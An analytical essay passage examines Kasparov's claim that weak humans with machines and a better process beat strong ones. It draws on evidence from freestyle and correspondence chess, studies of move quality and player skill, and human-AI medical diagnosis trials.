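Dieb Fritz is a better test, because it ran newer multiprocessor versions of ZackS's two main engines on faster hardware. Over the first two stages it scored 10 out of 15, against 12½ for ZackS. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 1.9 points over 15 games, so the result suggests, but doesn't establish, that Cramton and Stephen added something to their engines. A direct test of synergy would have required their three PCs to compete without them.

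### What made the process "better"

If ZackS was strong, there are several possible reasons. Cramton listed opening preparation, knowledge of the engines, use of databases and the way they selected moves. Only the last is clearly a process in Kasparov's sense. The others are things the two men had learned or prepared before the tournament, and preparation played a large part in the decisive game. Kasparov could reply that a good process includes preparing well, but then "better process" would cover almost everything a team does apart from raw chess skill and computing power, and the law would be of little use for deciding what to copy.

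Michael Drexel's results as Dr.Ex give Kasparov's claim some support. Drexel was a stronger player than the Americans, rated almost 2300, with experience of freestyle chess and two PCs much like their best one, but he finished well behind them in both stages. He blamed lost time in the opening and a broken connection in the qualifier, which are partly failures of process. However, he also had no human partner to share the analysis, and differences in preparation and luck may also have affected the result.

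The grandmasters' process is even harder to judge. Kasparov called it inferior, but he described nothing that Dobrov's team did worse. ChessBase's report on the final described the three grandmasters in the last four as "working very efficiently" with their computers and colleagues. Kasparov's explanation is circular because the only evidence that the winners had a better process is that they won. To avoid this, someone would have to judge the teams' methods before seeing the results, or have the same people and machines play with different methods.

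Kasparov seems to have been more cautious at first. According to Nickel, he wrote a magazine column about the event, "Chess 2.0", in which he shared most freestyle players' assumption that ZackS was an exception. His main point was that computer-assisted chess had great potential.

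## Tests of the law since 2005

Cramton and Stephen did not win another freestyle tournament. In June 2007, ZackS scored 4 out of 8 in the qualifier for the sixth PAL/CSS event and finished 54th of 112 entrants, as Nickel reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). A freestyle rating list in Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) ranked them 33rd, at 2616, above the grandmasters Petr Hába and Tony Kosten (both 2560) and below the grandmaster Baadur Jobava (2657). The three grandmasters had each played fewer than 30 rated freestyle games, so these gaps are uncertain. The list suggests that the two amateurs could compete with computer-assisted grandmasters, but not that they were generally better.

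### Engines against centaurs

Mission Control, the engine Rybka running on 32 processors without human help, finished first in the 2007 qualifier with five wins, three draws and no losses. Engines playing alone made up about half the field and took five of the ten qualifying places, so human help gave no visible advantage at this stage.

In the final, by contrast, a team led by Vasik Rajlich, an international master and Rybka's author, won with 6 points out of 9. Three more centaurs tied half a point behind, and Mission Control came sixth with 4 points. According to Nickel, the centaurs dominated the event, though one of the three, Dennis Breder, let his engine play alone in all but two of his games. Nine games is also a small sample. With 62% of the games drawn, a nine-game score between equal sides typically varies by nearly a point either way.

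One game does show how a person could help. In the first round, Mission Control faced a team led by Nick Carlin, an English IT expert. Carlin's team chose a sharp opening and castled on move 21, a fairly new idea that took the engine out of its prepared moves. The engine kept playing quickly in a position that needed long calculation. After a short analysis with their own computers, Carlin's team made a quiet bishop move on move 24 and gave up a rook on move 25. The attack depended on sacrificing a rook for a knight on move 30, which was beyond Mission Control's search depth when the bishop moved. Two moves later the engine searched for 11 minutes, found the sacrifice, and soon resigned. Carlin's team, a centaur with less computing power, had exploited this limit, known as the horizon effect.

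Ten years later, an engine entered as Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle event with $20,000 in prizes. The best centaur came third. This reversed the result of the 2007 final, though one tournament isn't enough to show that human help no longer improved an engine's play.

The economist Tyler Cowen's book *Average Is Over* (2013) treated freestyle chess as a model for future work, but in the same year he found it hard to see much advantage for centaurs over engines alone, and doubted that any advantage would last. In *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, a 2017 interview for Conversations with Tyler, Kasparov told Cowen he thought a centaur with the right operator could still beat the best machines. The result of the Ultimate Challenge supports Cowen's view, although Kasparov could argue that the losing centaurs had the wrong operators.

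Correspondence chess gives people the most time to improve on an engine. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, and its players have days to consider a move. Of 1,512 games in its world championship finals and candidates' sections from 2010 to 2013, 82% were draws, and by 2019 the figure at the top level had reached 97%. With so few decisive games, it is almost impossible to detect a better process from the results. The draws don't show that people add nothing, because a person might be preventing losses. Testing this would require entering unattended engines in the same events.

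### Judging the moves

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the quality of the moves instead of the results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he used the engine Stockfish 4 to judge 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments and 849 by engines alone in 2005–2008. Each performance contained at least 100 moves.

Regan first counted how often each entrant played Stockfish's preferred move. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places, including 8 of the top 10. He then measured average error, which is how much worse, in pawns, the entrants' moves were than Stockfish's choices. By this measure, the freestyle teams came slightly behind the engines.

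Agreement with Stockfish and average error can rank players differently because agreement treats every move other than Stockfish's choice as equally wrong. Suppose one player matches Stockfish on 99 moves out of 100 and loses three pawns' worth of advantage on the other. A second player matches it on only 60 moves but loses 0.02 of a pawn on each of the remaining 40. The first player's average error is 0.03 of a pawn per move and the second's is 0.008, so the second played better by Stockfish's evaluation, despite matching its moves far less often.

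High agreement may also come from the way centaurs work. A team that consults several engines and plays the move most of them recommend will tend to agree with another engine, whether or not that move is best. Regan removed one source of bias by switching to Stockfish from Rybka 3, which he had used to evaluate moves in an earlier version of the study. Many of the teams had played with older versions of Rybka, while Stockfish existed at the time of the tournaments only as an ancestor called Glaurung.

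Average error suits Kasparov's first comparison better, but the conditions were not equal. The engines' best results came from matches that gave each side two hours for its first 40 moves, while freestyle teams had 70 to 110 minutes, depending on the event. The extra time may explain some of the engines' results. Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds analysing a move, so some of the small errors it found may have been its own. Regan argues that quick analysis can still detect differences in quality over many moves. Neither measure can properly credit moves like those of Carlin's team, which set a particular opponent problems it would handle badly.

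### The same players with and without engines

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) provide the best evidence from chess on the second comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*. They followed 112 players who had taken part in centaur or engine tournaments, and collected the same players' ordinary tournament games from 2000 to 2017. They estimated how each player's Elo rating affected the chances of a win, draw or loss, allowing for the opponent's rating, the colour of the pieces, the time limit and other factors.

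In ordinary chess, a player whose rating was one standard deviation higher (183 points) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In 905 centaur games, the player's own rating had no detectable effect on winning and only a slight effect on avoiding losses. The opposing human's rating had a small effect on winning, estimated at about a tenth of its effect in ordinary games.

Krakowski and colleagues also found no relationship between the rating of a player's engine and the result, probably because everyone could download a top engine cheaply. Skill at working with engines did help. They estimated this skill from a player's earlier results in centaur chess, and found that an increase of one standard deviation raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points. The skill was unrelated to the player's ordinary chess rating.

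| Advantage of one standard deviation in | Ordinary games | Centaur games |
|---|---|---|
| Chess rating | 22 points more likely to win | No detectable effect on winning |
| Skill with engines | Not applicable | 7.6 points more likely to win |

These results support the second comparison. Once both sides have engines, chess strength loses most of its value, and a weaker player who is good with engines can expect to do better than a stronger one who isn't. The results also partly answer the objection that Kasparov judged the process better only because it had won, since Krakowski and colleagues measured skill on earlier games and used it to predict later ones.

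They did not find out what the skilful players were doing, though. Experience in centaur games made no difference once they allowed for skill, so tournament practice does not explain it. Players who had used more different engines lost less often, which suggests that knowing the engines' habits helped. But an extensive search found no explanation of exactly how people improved an engine's results in engine tournaments, where they choose and adjust the engine beforehand but do not intervene during play. As with ZackS, the skill could be largely preparation.

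Draws also leave fewer games for the skill to decide. They made up 39% of the ordinary games, 54% of the centaur games and 77% of the games between engines. Because centaurs played other centaurs, the study can't show whether any of them would have beaten an engine playing alone.

### When a person improves on the machine

Experiments in other fields often do test the machine on its own. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They expressed each difference in standard deviations so that they could average results from different tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

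The average hides an important split. Where people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination tended to beat both. Where the AI was better, adding a person tended to make things worse. Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose an AI answers a share *a* of questions correctly. The person corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and spoils a share *w* of its right answers. The team's accuracy is

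a + (1 − a)c − aw.

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person catches half its mistakes, those corrections add 5 percentage points to the team's accuracy. The team beats the AI alone only if the person spoils fewer than one in 18 of the right answers. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the limit falls to about one in 200. A person who catches the same share of mistakes can therefore go from raising the team's accuracy to lowering it as the AI improves.

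This counts against the first comparison, which pairs a weak human with a machine. Kasparov could reply that most of these teams lacked a better process. In a typical experiment, the AI gave its answer and the person made the final decision, which is only one way to divide the work. To test this reply, researchers need to vary the procedure while keeping the AI the same.

Everett and colleagues did this for medical diagnosis in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians worked through written cases with a specially configured chatbot. The clinician and the chatbot assessed each case independently, and the chatbot then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians saw the AI's opinion first in one version of the procedure and gave their own first in the other.

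| Who made the diagnosis | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who gave their opinion first | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

Both procedures clearly beat conventional resources, and the benefit to clinicians was large. The difference between the two procedures could have been due to chance, so the trial did not prove that the order of opinions matters. It also found no synergy, because the differences between the teams and the AI alone were small enough to be chance.

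A structured procedure may still be better than none. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 as they liked. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. Physicians who had a strong machine but no method for using it gained little, which is the situation Kasparov had in mind when he wrote of an inferior process. But the two trials used different AI set-ups, so the procedure may not explain the larger gain in 2025.

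The strongest evidence for synergy comes from combining human and AI answers by formula, so that no participant can overrule another. In *Human–AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes* (2025), Zöller and colleagues took 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had already given for 2,133 written cases and combined them with lists from five AI models. The mixed groups were more accurate than single physicians, groups of physicians, single models and groups of models. People and AI made different kinds of mistakes, so when one missed the right diagnosis, the other often supplied it.

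This supports the idea behind the first comparison, because a way of combining answers let people improve on machines that outperformed most of them. However, the conditions differed considerably from those the law describes, because the people were medically trained and a formula, rather than a person, settled the disagreements. Stronger AI models have also since replaced those in all three medical studies, leaving fewer mistakes for people to correct.

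### How long the advantage lasts

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks software engineering is going through the same change as chess. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* summarises his argument from a February 2026 podcast. Fifteen to twenty years earlier, he said, a person who checked an engine's moves could beat both an engine and a person playing alone, but engines had since overtaken such teams. He said engineers and AI were in a "centaur phase", in which the two together do better than either alone, but that this phase might be "very brief".

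Amodei's history is roughly right, since it covers the 2007 final, though engines alone were already winning some stages by then. It is less clear whether software will follow chess. Chess has a fixed goal, but a software engineer often has to work out what the customer needs before anyone can judge the code. An AI that writes better code than any engineer would end the centaur phase for writing code. People might still be useful in choosing what to build, but only for as long as they chose better than the AI did. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the forecast, because Anthropic sells AI for programming.

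Kasparov had expected engines to make their human partners redundant in chess, but he has not drawn Amodei's conclusion about other work. In the 2026 Washington Post interview, he argued that AI's progress had come mainly from a huge increase in computing power, and that this was not enough. He cited Moravec's paradox, that chess and calculation are easy for machines but things a toddler does without effort, such as walking or picking up an object, are hard. According to Skai.gr's translation, he said that neither he nor those who predict superintelligence have a final answer about what intelligence is. In the English excerpts that Friedel published, he called the machine "an amplifier" of both good and bad, and said the danger lies in the people who use it.

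An amplifier needs someone to supply the signal, so this fits Kasparov's old belief in partnership. But his claim is about who sets the goals, while Amodei's is about who does the work better, and both could be right. Kasparov (2026) even gives an example that fits Amodei's claim in his September essay, *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI*. He lists self-driving cars among the benefits of AI and describes them as much safer than cars with human drivers. Passengers choose the destination, but the added safety does not come from a person helping to drive.
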